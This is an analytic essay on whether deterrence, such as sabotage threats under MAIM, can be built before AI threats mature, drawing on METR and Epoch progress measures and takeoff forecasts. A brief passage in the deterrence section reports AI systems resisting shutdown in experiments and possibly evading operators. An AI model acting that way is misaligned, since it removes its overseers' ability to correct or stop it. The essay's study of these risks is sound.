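# Whether deterrence can be established before a fast-moving AI threat matures

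## What deterrence is and why its timing is in question

Deterrence means trying to prevent a hostile act by persuading whoever is considering it that it would do them more harm than good or would probably fail. Before the atomic bomb existed, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had written about deterrence as a principle of criminal punishment, under the name "determent", and strategists of the 1930s had applied similar reasoning to mass air raids. It became central to Western strategy after the Soviet Union tested an atomic device in August 1949. Analysts now ask whether deterrence could also work against the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and whether anyone could establish it soon enough given how quickly AI changes.

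### The parts of a deterrent

Lawrence Freedman, in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* (2021), explains deterrence using two parties, A and B. A deters B when B comes to believe that it would lose more from a particular step than it could gain. Even if A has strong forces and fully intends to use them, deterrence fails if B thinks A is bluffing or never notices the threat.

There are two ways to bring B to that belief. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, for instance by stationing enough troops in an invader's path. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains even if the act succeeds, such as economic sanctions or nuclear retaliation. Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher writing in the same volume as Freedman, reports that most of the classic studies rate denial as more reliable. An attacker can see troops on the spot, but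 can always hope that the defender will shrink from a costly or dangerous reprisal.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses Taiwan as an example of deterrence. The United States wants to deter China from invading the island. It holds out the possibility of military intervention, which might defeat the invasion (denial), and of severe economic consequences, which would hurt China even if the invasion succeeded (punishment). The start of a large-scale attack is the red line, the act or threshold that triggers the threatened response. The United States leaves this line implicit and does not promise to fight, a policy known as strategic ambiguity.

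A red line is useful only if the deterrer can tell when a rival has crossed it, and only if the rival cannot reach its goal by staying just short of it. Rivals test the second condition by "salami slicing", taking small steps that each seem too minor to justify a major response. For AI, the line is hard to draw at all. Participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) pointed out that the more precisely a threshold is defined, for example as a benchmark score, the less closely it matches the danger it was meant to capture.

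A threat is credible if the rival believes the deterrer is able and willing to carry it out. Mazarr's examples of failed deterrence are Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990, where the United States did not make clear beforehand that it would fight, and the aggressors convinced themselves that they could finish their conquest and leave it to face the result. Deterrence can fail even after careful preparation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that deterrence will never be fully predictable and that a state relying on it must also hedge against its failure.

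Nuclear deterrence also requires a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. In the mid-1950s, analysts at RAND showed that a well-designed first strike might destroy an opponent's weapons before the opponent could use them. Missile submarines became the main remedy. Sam Winter-Levy told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that a navy hunting for them has to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean.

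A small formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows what the second strike does to an attacker's calculation. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the victim, D the damage the attacker suffers if it does not, and I the cost of mounting the strike. Attacking breaks even when the prize is worth

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With invented values of D = 100 and I = 1, a strike with a 90% chance of working is worthwhile if the prize is worth more than about 12. With a 10% chance, the prize has to be worth more than 910. The threshold grows without limit as π, the chance that the strike works, approaches zero, so each side can safely wait.

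### What the AI terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) uses several definitions, most of which also require some autonomy.

Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The political scientist James Fearon calls wording like this more a placeholder than a definition, because nobody can describe abilities that are by hypothesis beyond what we can conceive. He prefers to ask what a superintelligence still couldn't do.

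A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist or effectively retaliate. Oscar Delaney stresses in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the size of the lead matters and that there is no single finish line, so a country would not automatically dominate its rival by reaching superintelligence a week earlier.

Intelligence recursion is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors rather than assist human scientists. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) consider it the most plausible route to AI dominance, because research at machine speed could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one.

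### Who would be deterred, and from what

The phrase "deterring the AI threat" combines several problems. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from a RAND newsletter, distinguishes three dangers that one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is meant to reduce at once: domination by one state, misuse by terrorists, and loss of control over the AI itself. For deterrence, it is better to classify the dangers by the act to be deterred and the party that must be persuaded not to commit it.

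The most familiar case is a state using AI-enabled force, such as a crippling cyberattack or an invasion led by drone swarms. The target of deterrence is the government that would order the attack, and other states could threaten it largely in the ways they already do. The new worry is that AI might help an attacker disable the victim's ability to retaliate.

A second possible target of deterrence is a rival's development of superintelligence. Other states would need to deter the government that runs the project or lets its companies run it. The research takes place on that government's own territory, most of it is hard to tell apart from ordinary commercial work, and the government may expect an enormous reward from it. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), other states would threaten to sabotage the project.

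A state that leads in AI will in turn want to deter preventive attack, meaning an attack meant to stop it from becoming stronger later, when it is not about to attack anyone. The party to deter is now the government that fears being left behind. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume on the AGI race, lists missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination among the possible methods. The threat of retaliation in kind might not deter such a government, because a state that is losing the race could be quite willing to sacrifice its own AI sector to destroy its rival's. Deterring preventive attack also conflicts directly with deterring the development of superintelligence, which relies on threatening the same strikes on data centres. A country that hardens its data centres makes preventive attack less attractive, but it also makes its own project harder to deter.

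Unlike states, criminals, terrorists and other small groups may have no territory to threaten, and often nobody knows who they are. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, Joseph Nye compares much hostile behaviour online to crime, which states deter imperfectly, and warns against thinking of it in terms of nuclear retaliation. He says that, besides punishment and denial, attackers can be restrained by norms and by entanglement, meaning mutual dependence that makes an attack harm the attacker too. Fearon expects small groups with weapons of mass destruction to be a more serious consequence of AGI than conquest by a great power. He argues that if AGI let anyone design and release a deadly pathogen, some of the world's eight billion people would try. Against such people, vaccines and well-defended computer systems would probably be more useful than threats.

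Deterrence cannot be relied on against an AI system that has escaped human control. Gruetzemacher (2026) treats such a loss of control as an incident to contain, much as one would plan for a disaster. A threat against a state works because the threatener knows roughly what the government values and can expect it to weigh what it would lose against what it would gain. Neither assumption is safe for an AI system. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that engineers cannot tell from a large neural network's parameters how it will react in a new situation, and that a misaligned system has learned to pursue something other than what its makers intended. Some systems have resisted shutdown in experiments, so the prospect of shutdown might well influence such a system, but nobody could be confident how. The threat might only lead it to evade its operators sooner. Deterrence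 can address this hazard indirectly, through the governments and companies whose projects would create it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a state's allies would have reason to object to a reckless project, since a loss of control would endanger them as well.

### Two tests of time

Freedman argues that deterrence works best when red lines have become settled over time and are backed by known capabilities. It works less well when governments must put threats together in a hurry for a one-off situation. Threats can also come too late to deter at all. Once an adversary has taken what it wanted, there is nothing left to deter, and it can use threats of its own to protect the new status quo.

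The first test is therefore whether build-up time, the time A needs to put the requirements of deterrence in place, is shorter than the time until the threat matures. During build-up, A has to settle on a red line, acquire the means to monitor it, prepare a response, and convince B that all this is real. The threat has matured once someone can use the capability to do serious strategic harm; a laboratory demonstration is not enough.

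Military hardware takes a long time to build and change. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites the first American Columbia-class missile submarine, on which work formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. If AI speeds up science appreciably, an adversary could find ways around a deterrent faster than its owner can modify it. The contributors to the volume on the AGI race disagree about how much time there is. Miles Brundage expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027, while Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put AGI in the early to mid-2030s. Mueller did not expect it before the 2030s and thought armies and economies would need more than a few further years to absorb it. An eleven-year programme begun in 2025, when they wrote, would end in 2036, which is too late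 on the first two estimates and perhaps just in time on the third. Espionage and cyber sabotage are quicker to prepare, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely do such work against rivals.

Once deterrence exists, a second test applies to each move by a rival. The deterrer's response time must be shorter than the rival's breakout time. Response time is how long the deterrer needs to detect the move, assess it, decide and act. Breakout time is how long the rival needs, after crossing the red line, to gain the capability that the line was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. Abecassis thinks a recursion could go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond.

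The margin can also change after an agreement has begun. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower six months behind. In the main example, a follower that breaks the pause at the start needs 12.0 months to catch up, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. The monitoring needed to deter a follower is inversely proportional to this window, so the one with equal computing power requires about 2.7 times as much. In the variants where a window exists at the start, it is shorter by month 24, so a regime that passes the second test in its first year may fail it in its third.

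The second test is stricter for some kinds of deterrence than for others. Sabotage meant to deny a rival its goal has to happen before the breakout is complete. Punishment can come afterwards if the means of punishing survive, which a secure second strike ensures. If the breakout would itself disarm the victim, punishment also has to come before the breakout is complete.

A country can pass either test and still fail the other. Suppose that country B will be able to build a dangerous AI system in five years, and that country A needs three years to set up its red line, monitoring and sabotage tools. A passes the first test with two years to spare. But once B crosses the line, it needs only six weeks to finish the system. A's analysts take three weeks to notice and four more to rule out ordinary commercial work, the government takes two to decide, and the sabotage takes one. The response takes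 ten weeks in total, so A fails the second test by four weeks. Now suppose instead that A could respond in three weeks but needs seven years to prepare. It would pass the second test but fail the first, because B could act in year five, before A was ready.

In the first version, A could set the red line earlier, perhaps at the construction of any very large data centre, and so turn six weeks into a year or more. Abecassis favours such earlier lines, drawn around chip manufacture or concentrations of computing power, and accepts that they would delay some of the benefits of AI. Inspections inside B's facilities would also help by shortening A's response time, but A would have to negotiate them first, which would lengthen the build-up.

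Writers take three positions on this question. Fearon holds that the deterrence that matters most between great powers already exists, because a country that can destroy some of an attacker's cities remains too dangerous to invade, whatever AI the attacker has. Hendrycks and Khoja hold that states can build a new form of deterrence in time, starting with the spying and sabotage they can already carry out and adding verification later. Others hold that this cannot be done. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts the method, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds nothing in an AGI race that could serve as a second strike, because the winner would either control its AGI and dominate every rival or lose control of it and ruin them all.

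## How fast AI capability is growing and could grow

Whether a state has time to build a deterrent depends on when the threat will mature. Researchers cannot measure that date directly, so they measure how capable AI models are and how quickly they improve. By late 2026, the debate relied mostly on three such measures. All three indicate faster progress than a few years earlier, but they give different estimates of when the change happened and how large it was.

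### Three measures of progress

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, rates models by how long the tasks they can do would take a human expert. METR uses more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and averages their successful times. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve giving the chance of success as a function of human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, not that it can work unattended for two hours. When an agent can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

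Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's time horizon estimates: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024. Its revised series puts the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months.

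The most recent time-horizon estimates are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left few that could show the limit of its ability. METR (2026) had already noted in January that even its enlarged task set contained relatively few tasks that were too hard for the newest models. In March, METR (2026) reported a modelling mistake and lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% to correct it. In May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The horizon therefore tracks progress well up to early 2026, but it is a poor guide to whether progress has accelerated since.

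METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. A computer can score them, they need no background knowledge of a project, and they involve no colleagues. One study summarised in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass a standard automated test. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace much human work. That conclusion seems too strong. If METR overstates all the human times by the same proportion, every horizon is too long but the doubling time is still right. Only an error concentrated in the longest tasks would distort the trend.

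The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale so that Epoch can still rank new models after older tests become too easy. The best score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. Epoch put the trend at 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models not trained to reason through a problem before answering. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous leader. The record rose by about 15 points in the eight months between GPT-5.4 Pro and Fable 5.2, or about 23 points a year. That rate is rough, because Epoch revises the scale as it adds data, and a point on the index does not correspond to a fixed amount of ability.

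Both measures show an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI found that its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, and that METR's horizon had grown 40% faster since October 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both measures rely on tasks with answers a computer can check, which are the tasks companies can most easily train on. When Epoch AI compared four measures, three accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth showed no acceleration. It was built on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that allows five attempts at working code and no outside tools.

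Pretraining loss concerns an earlier stage of a model's life. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a huge body of text. They then refine it, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Loss measures how badly the raw model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens),

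where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disclosed the figures for its own models, measured on its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% to 47% between the first of these and the last.

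*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, of kinds he can't specify, at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in five or six months at the new rate and in roughly three years at the old one. The time available to build a deterrent therefore depends heavily on which rate continues.

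There are reasons not to extend the steeper line very far. OpenAI credits most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) attributes the jump to a backlog, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the slope should flatten when the backlog runs out. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens from GPT-4o onwards. Such an error could make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were and so exaggerate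 the ratio of seven, but it could hardly produce the steep fall that came two years after the change.

Loss also doesn't capture what happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The comparison comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), who released Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and argued against using loss alone as a speed limit for the industry. In another of his examples, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a much lower capability score (137 against 149). An observer who tracked only OpenAI's loss would have seen little change in the almost three years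 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while METR's horizon went from minutes to hours.

None of the three measures covers the further delay between a capable model and a usable weapon.

### The feedback from AI research to AI progress

Extrapolating any of these trends assumes that the people and methods behind them stay much the same, but they may change because AI can do AI research. Better models speed up research, which produces better models sooner. In the extreme case, progress keeps accelerating through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls this a software intelligence explosion.

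Whether that can happen depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Let S be software efficiency, meaning the amount of AI work a developer gets from a given quantity of chips, and let r be the number of doublings of S gained per doubling of cumulative research input. Doubling S once then requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. A human workforce of constant size would therefore take longer over every doubling, whatever the value of r. But if AI does the research, doubling S also doubles the workforce, because the same chips now run twice as many AI researchers. That halves the time, so each doubling takes

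2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If the first takes six months, the rest follow like this:

| r | Each doubling relative to the last | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 4.2 months | 8 days | about 20 months |
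| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 8.1 months | 7 years | about 27 years |

The three cases look alike at first. The first two doublings together take about 10, 12 and 14 months in the three cases, and measurement error of the size described above could easily hide that difference. With r = 2, the first five doublings take about 17 months and the last five only 3, so most of the gain arrives at the end, when a rival has least time to respond. Forethought's estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so the model gives the conditions for an explosion but doesn't predict one.

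It also leaves out the chips needed for experiments. An AI researcher still has to train models to test an idea, and a larger workforce on the same chips has less computing power per researcher. Suppose doubling S therefore multiplies research output by 2^a, with a less than 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. With r = 2 and a = 0.5, the ratio is exactly 1, and ten doublings take 60 months instead of 20. How low a is in practice is disputed, since more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs.

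The length of training runs sets another limit. gw quotes outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months. An improvement that needs a new run of that size cannot arrive in 8 days, whatever r is, although improvements to reinforcement learning or to the way models are used might. The doublings also cannot continue forever. Pachocki points out that text is inherently unpredictable to some degree, so loss has a floor, though nobody knows where it is.

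He still thinks a sudden change is plausible. Deep learning relies more on experiment than mathematics does, but its researchers have often missed simple insights for years. He says that as soon as 2027, AI could conceivably bring a burst of advances in pretraining like the recent one in mathematics. Recent training runs also give some reason to doubt that computing power is a tight constraint. IT之家, citing Kaplan's post, reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and many took far fewer.

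### Has the feedback started?

The most direct evidence comes from METR researchers' examination of Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, reported in Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*. They used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. That version adds internal benchmarks, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, so its scores don't match Epoch's. METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had improved its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The researchers guessed that about 80% of the current speed-up came from AI's help with research.

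Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, the feedback just described) summarises METR's reasoning. Anthropic's computing power grew, but METR ruled that out as the source of the speed-up. A hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. Rodriguez also notes that Anthropic had said it would tighten security and monitoring if AI drove two years of progress in one. The company's August risk report denied that its models had reached that point. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks they already had. Foreign governments are unlikely to find such a threshold easy to police if a company and its invited examiners can disagree about whether the company has crossed it.

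Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis behind METR's finding that no bottleneck was likely to stop the acceleration within twelve months. METR changed its view on that point several times during the investigation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots the published graph and finds that a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, fits quite well. This version still contains an acceleration within METR's range.

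In an informal survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up from AI at about 12 times, a figure METR considered unreliable. They also said in interviews that AI helps human researchers but doesn't yet contribute autonomously to the most crucial parts of training, a role well short of intelligence recursion.

AI did much worse in an experiment that left it to do research alone. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% gain in speed. Each agent could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that humans become better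 value than the agents above a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be used, though many were not very original.

These small gains are compatible with a real speed-up at Anthropic. Agents can write code and run experiments quickly when a person chooses the ideas and judges the results, but still do badly when they have to choose and judge too. This matters for the feedback model, which assumes that AI does all the research. If AI made three quarters of the work instantaneous and left the rest to people, research would go four times as fast and then stop accelerating. AI research seems, on the evidence so far, to be at a stage like this, with the human share shrinking at a rate nobody has measured well. The NanoGPT test covered older models than the ones now on sale, so it describes mid-2026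 better than the end of the year.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws on records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of tasks that AI completed with 80% reliability in OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart or the AI 2027 scenario would predict, and Naam finds that the gap widened every month. This is good evidence against treating METR's time horizon as a forecast of what AI will do in an office or laboratory. It is weaker evidence about METR's finding itself, because Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable records.

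### Forecasts of the takeoff

Forecasters disagree about both when AI will take over AI research and how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. The date determines how long states have to build a deterrent. The interval that follows, often called the takeoff, would roughly equal breakout time if the red line were the start of an intelligence recursion.

On the fastest view, takeoff would last days or weeks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment, argued in 2008 that an AI improving itself would probably gain ability over weeks or hours, not years. In the feedback model, a takeoff this fast requires a short first doubling as well as a large r, because ten doublings can't take less time than the first. With r = 2, all ten fit into a month only if the first takes about nine days, and experiments and training runs would have to be quick enough to allow that.

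Most recent quantitative estimates put the takeoff at months to years. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, and their case for sabotage as a deterrent relies on this timescale. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

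The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has changed its forecast date the most. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main reason is METR's study of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of their scenario. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a number whose supporting evidence Anthropic redacted.

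Others read the same study more cautiously. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and advises against any plan that fails if the crucial events come later. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones describes such a short timeline as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

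The third view is that progress will stay gradual and uneven. The economist Robin Hanson argued for this against Yudkowsky in 2008. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to take decades to work out how to use AI, and Naam's records of messy office work are consistent with this. But slow adoption across an economy would not by itself protect a rival state, since one laboratory with one very capable system might do harm.

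These dates have been unstable. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the AI Futures Project had just moved its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, mostly because METR's horizon was doubling faster. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) called the horizon a weak basis for forecasting, since nobody knows what task length would amount to full automation. It favoured extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers, and its dates moved only slightly. The METR report and the jump to 2027 came after that. The dates refer to different milestones, so they don't form a single series, but a government that began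 a three-year programme based on the January forecast would have had reason by November to think it would finish too late.

The METR report surprised other forecasters too. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, at or below the bottom of METR's range. Anthropic had come closer some weeks before the report, when its documentation for Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times. Earlier in the year, Benjamin Todd had judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was probably helping researchers too little to cause a large acceleration.

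If METR's estimate is right, these forecasters all underestimated progress, which is a reason to give the earlier dates more weight than a cautious planner naturally would. Their record is less useful for predicting how long a takeoff would last, because the acceleration METR measured happened while people still directed the research.

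## From a capable model to a usable weapon

A high benchmark score doesn't by itself give anyone a weapon. For a physical weapon, someone still has to discover a useful idea, turn it into a design, test it, produce it in quantity, integrate it into armed forces that know how to operate it, and become confident enough in it to risk a war. The threat matures only towards the end of these steps, so the longer they take, the more time a rival has to build a deterrent.

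AI shortens the first two steps most, because they are mostly reading, calculating and writing code. For a swarm of attack drones, a capable model might write the control software and compare thousands of simulated airframes within days. Engineers then have to test real drones in wind and under radio jamming. A factory has to obtain motors, batteries and explosives, and soldiers have to learn to use the swarm alongside artillery and infantry. Even then, a commander can't be sure how the swarm will perform against an enemy who has had time to prepare.

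### Why weapons take so long

Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, uses drone swarms to argue that implementation causes its own delays. Even if an AGI has brilliant ideas, somebody has to set up factories and production processes and make a thousand small policy decisions. The armed forces then face thousands more before they can use the result. Different parts of an organisation also have conflicting goals and withhold information, and a cleverer adviser doesn't remove those conflicts. Fearon makes an exception for well-defined problems whose solution is almost the finished product, such as finding a new drug or vaccine.

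The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reported in June 2025 that major American weapons programmes were expected to take almost twelve years on average from their formal start to deliver even an initial capability.

Speeding up research and design alone would not shorten such a programme much. Suppose its twelve years consist of five for research and design, three for testing, three for production and one for training (the split is invented). If AI makes research and design ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the programme still takes seven and a half years. If AI also doubles the speed of everything else, it takes four. Only a tenfold speed-up at every step would bring it down to about fourteen months.

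Mazarr reaches a similar conclusion in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. He is more doubtful than Fearon about biology. He thinks that biology, like strategic decision-making, is too complex and unpredictable for greater intelligence to produce proportionately greater results. Even where AI helps a great deal, he expects many of its advantages to take years to appear, because people have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods. No single moment would then give one country the chance to dominate the rest. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic weakens his expectation that models will improve gradually. It doesn't refute his conclusion about dominance, because most of the delays he describes begin after a model has the relevant ability.

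The last step, confidence, may be the hardest to speed up. Planners can't rehearse a surprise attack on a rival's nuclear forces, for example, and Fearon points out that simulations of such one-off events depend on assumptions nobody can check. An AGI's forecast might be better than a human one, but the AGI's owner would struggle to tell. He adds that AI-assisted hacking could make every military less sure of its own equipment, because commanders wouldn't know whether an enemy had already compromised it. If both sides were about equally unsure, starting a war would be slightly less attractive, though a leader who trusted an untested system too much could still attack.

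### Whether AI could shorten the later steps

These arguments assume that human workers and institutions will keep carrying out the later steps at roughly their present speed. AI might change that too. It could plan tests and production while the design is still changing, and replace some test flights with simulation. It could guide ordinary workers through unfamiliar tasks, so a car plant could switch to making drones without lengthy retraining. AI agents could take over much of the contracting and coordination that make up Fearon's thousands of decisions. Eventually AI might control robots that build more robots and factories. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume as Fearon, says decisions by AI companies already shift the competitive balance within weeks and months, and he expects the pace to increase as faster-than-human AI contributes to innovation.

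The case for compressed timelines is strongest for small, cheap weapons. Twelve years is an average for the most expensive programmes, and a drone made of commercial parts takes far less time. Fearon himself says drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine stall Russian advances. The case is weaker for large systems, because a simulation is only as accurate as the physical measurements behind it. Robot-built industry would also start from a small base. A stock of robots and factories that doubled every year would take ten years to grow a thousandfold, or five years if it doubled every six months.

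Fearon accepts part of this case. He thinks the greatest military benefit of AGI may go to whichever country uses it to make its defence industry radically more efficient, but he expects success to depend more on politics and organisation than on the AGI. The disagreement is about whether AI can replace slow institutions or only advise them. A government at war, or one that feared losing a race, might hand over more decisions than Fearon expects. Evidence from test ranges and factories would be more useful than benchmark scores for judging whether compression has begun.

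### Attacks that need no factory

Software can go from discovery to use almost without delay, as a comparison of the steps shows.

| Step | New drone or missile | Cyberattack with existing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | AI can shorten it greatly | An automated scan finds a weak point in minutes |
| Design | AI can shorten it greatly | AI works out a route into the system |
| Testing | Simulation helps, but real trials remain | The attacker simply tries it on the target |
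| Production | Factories, parts and materials | Copying a file |
| Integration | Training, supply and tactics | Almost none for a thief; much more for an army |
| Confidence | Complete only in war | A thief can afford to fail often; an army may not |

The South Korean bank breaches of autumn 2026 closely matched the cyberattack column. Between late September and early October, attackers targeted at least nine banks. The security firm CrowdStrike found that the hacker it traced had used an AI agent called Artex and relied mostly on one of DeepSeek's models, as The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports. Artex is built for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. A Chinese security engineer published it in 2026, and users can connect it to models such as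 ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026).

Lim Jong-in of Korea University told The Korea Times he thought human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale (*How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, 2026). The damage was limited. Shinhan Bank said the breach affected about 25,000 of its customers, exposing details such as incomes and loan limits, while two other large banks reported 119 and 89 affected customers. The attackers got into weaker supporting networks, not the banks' core systems.

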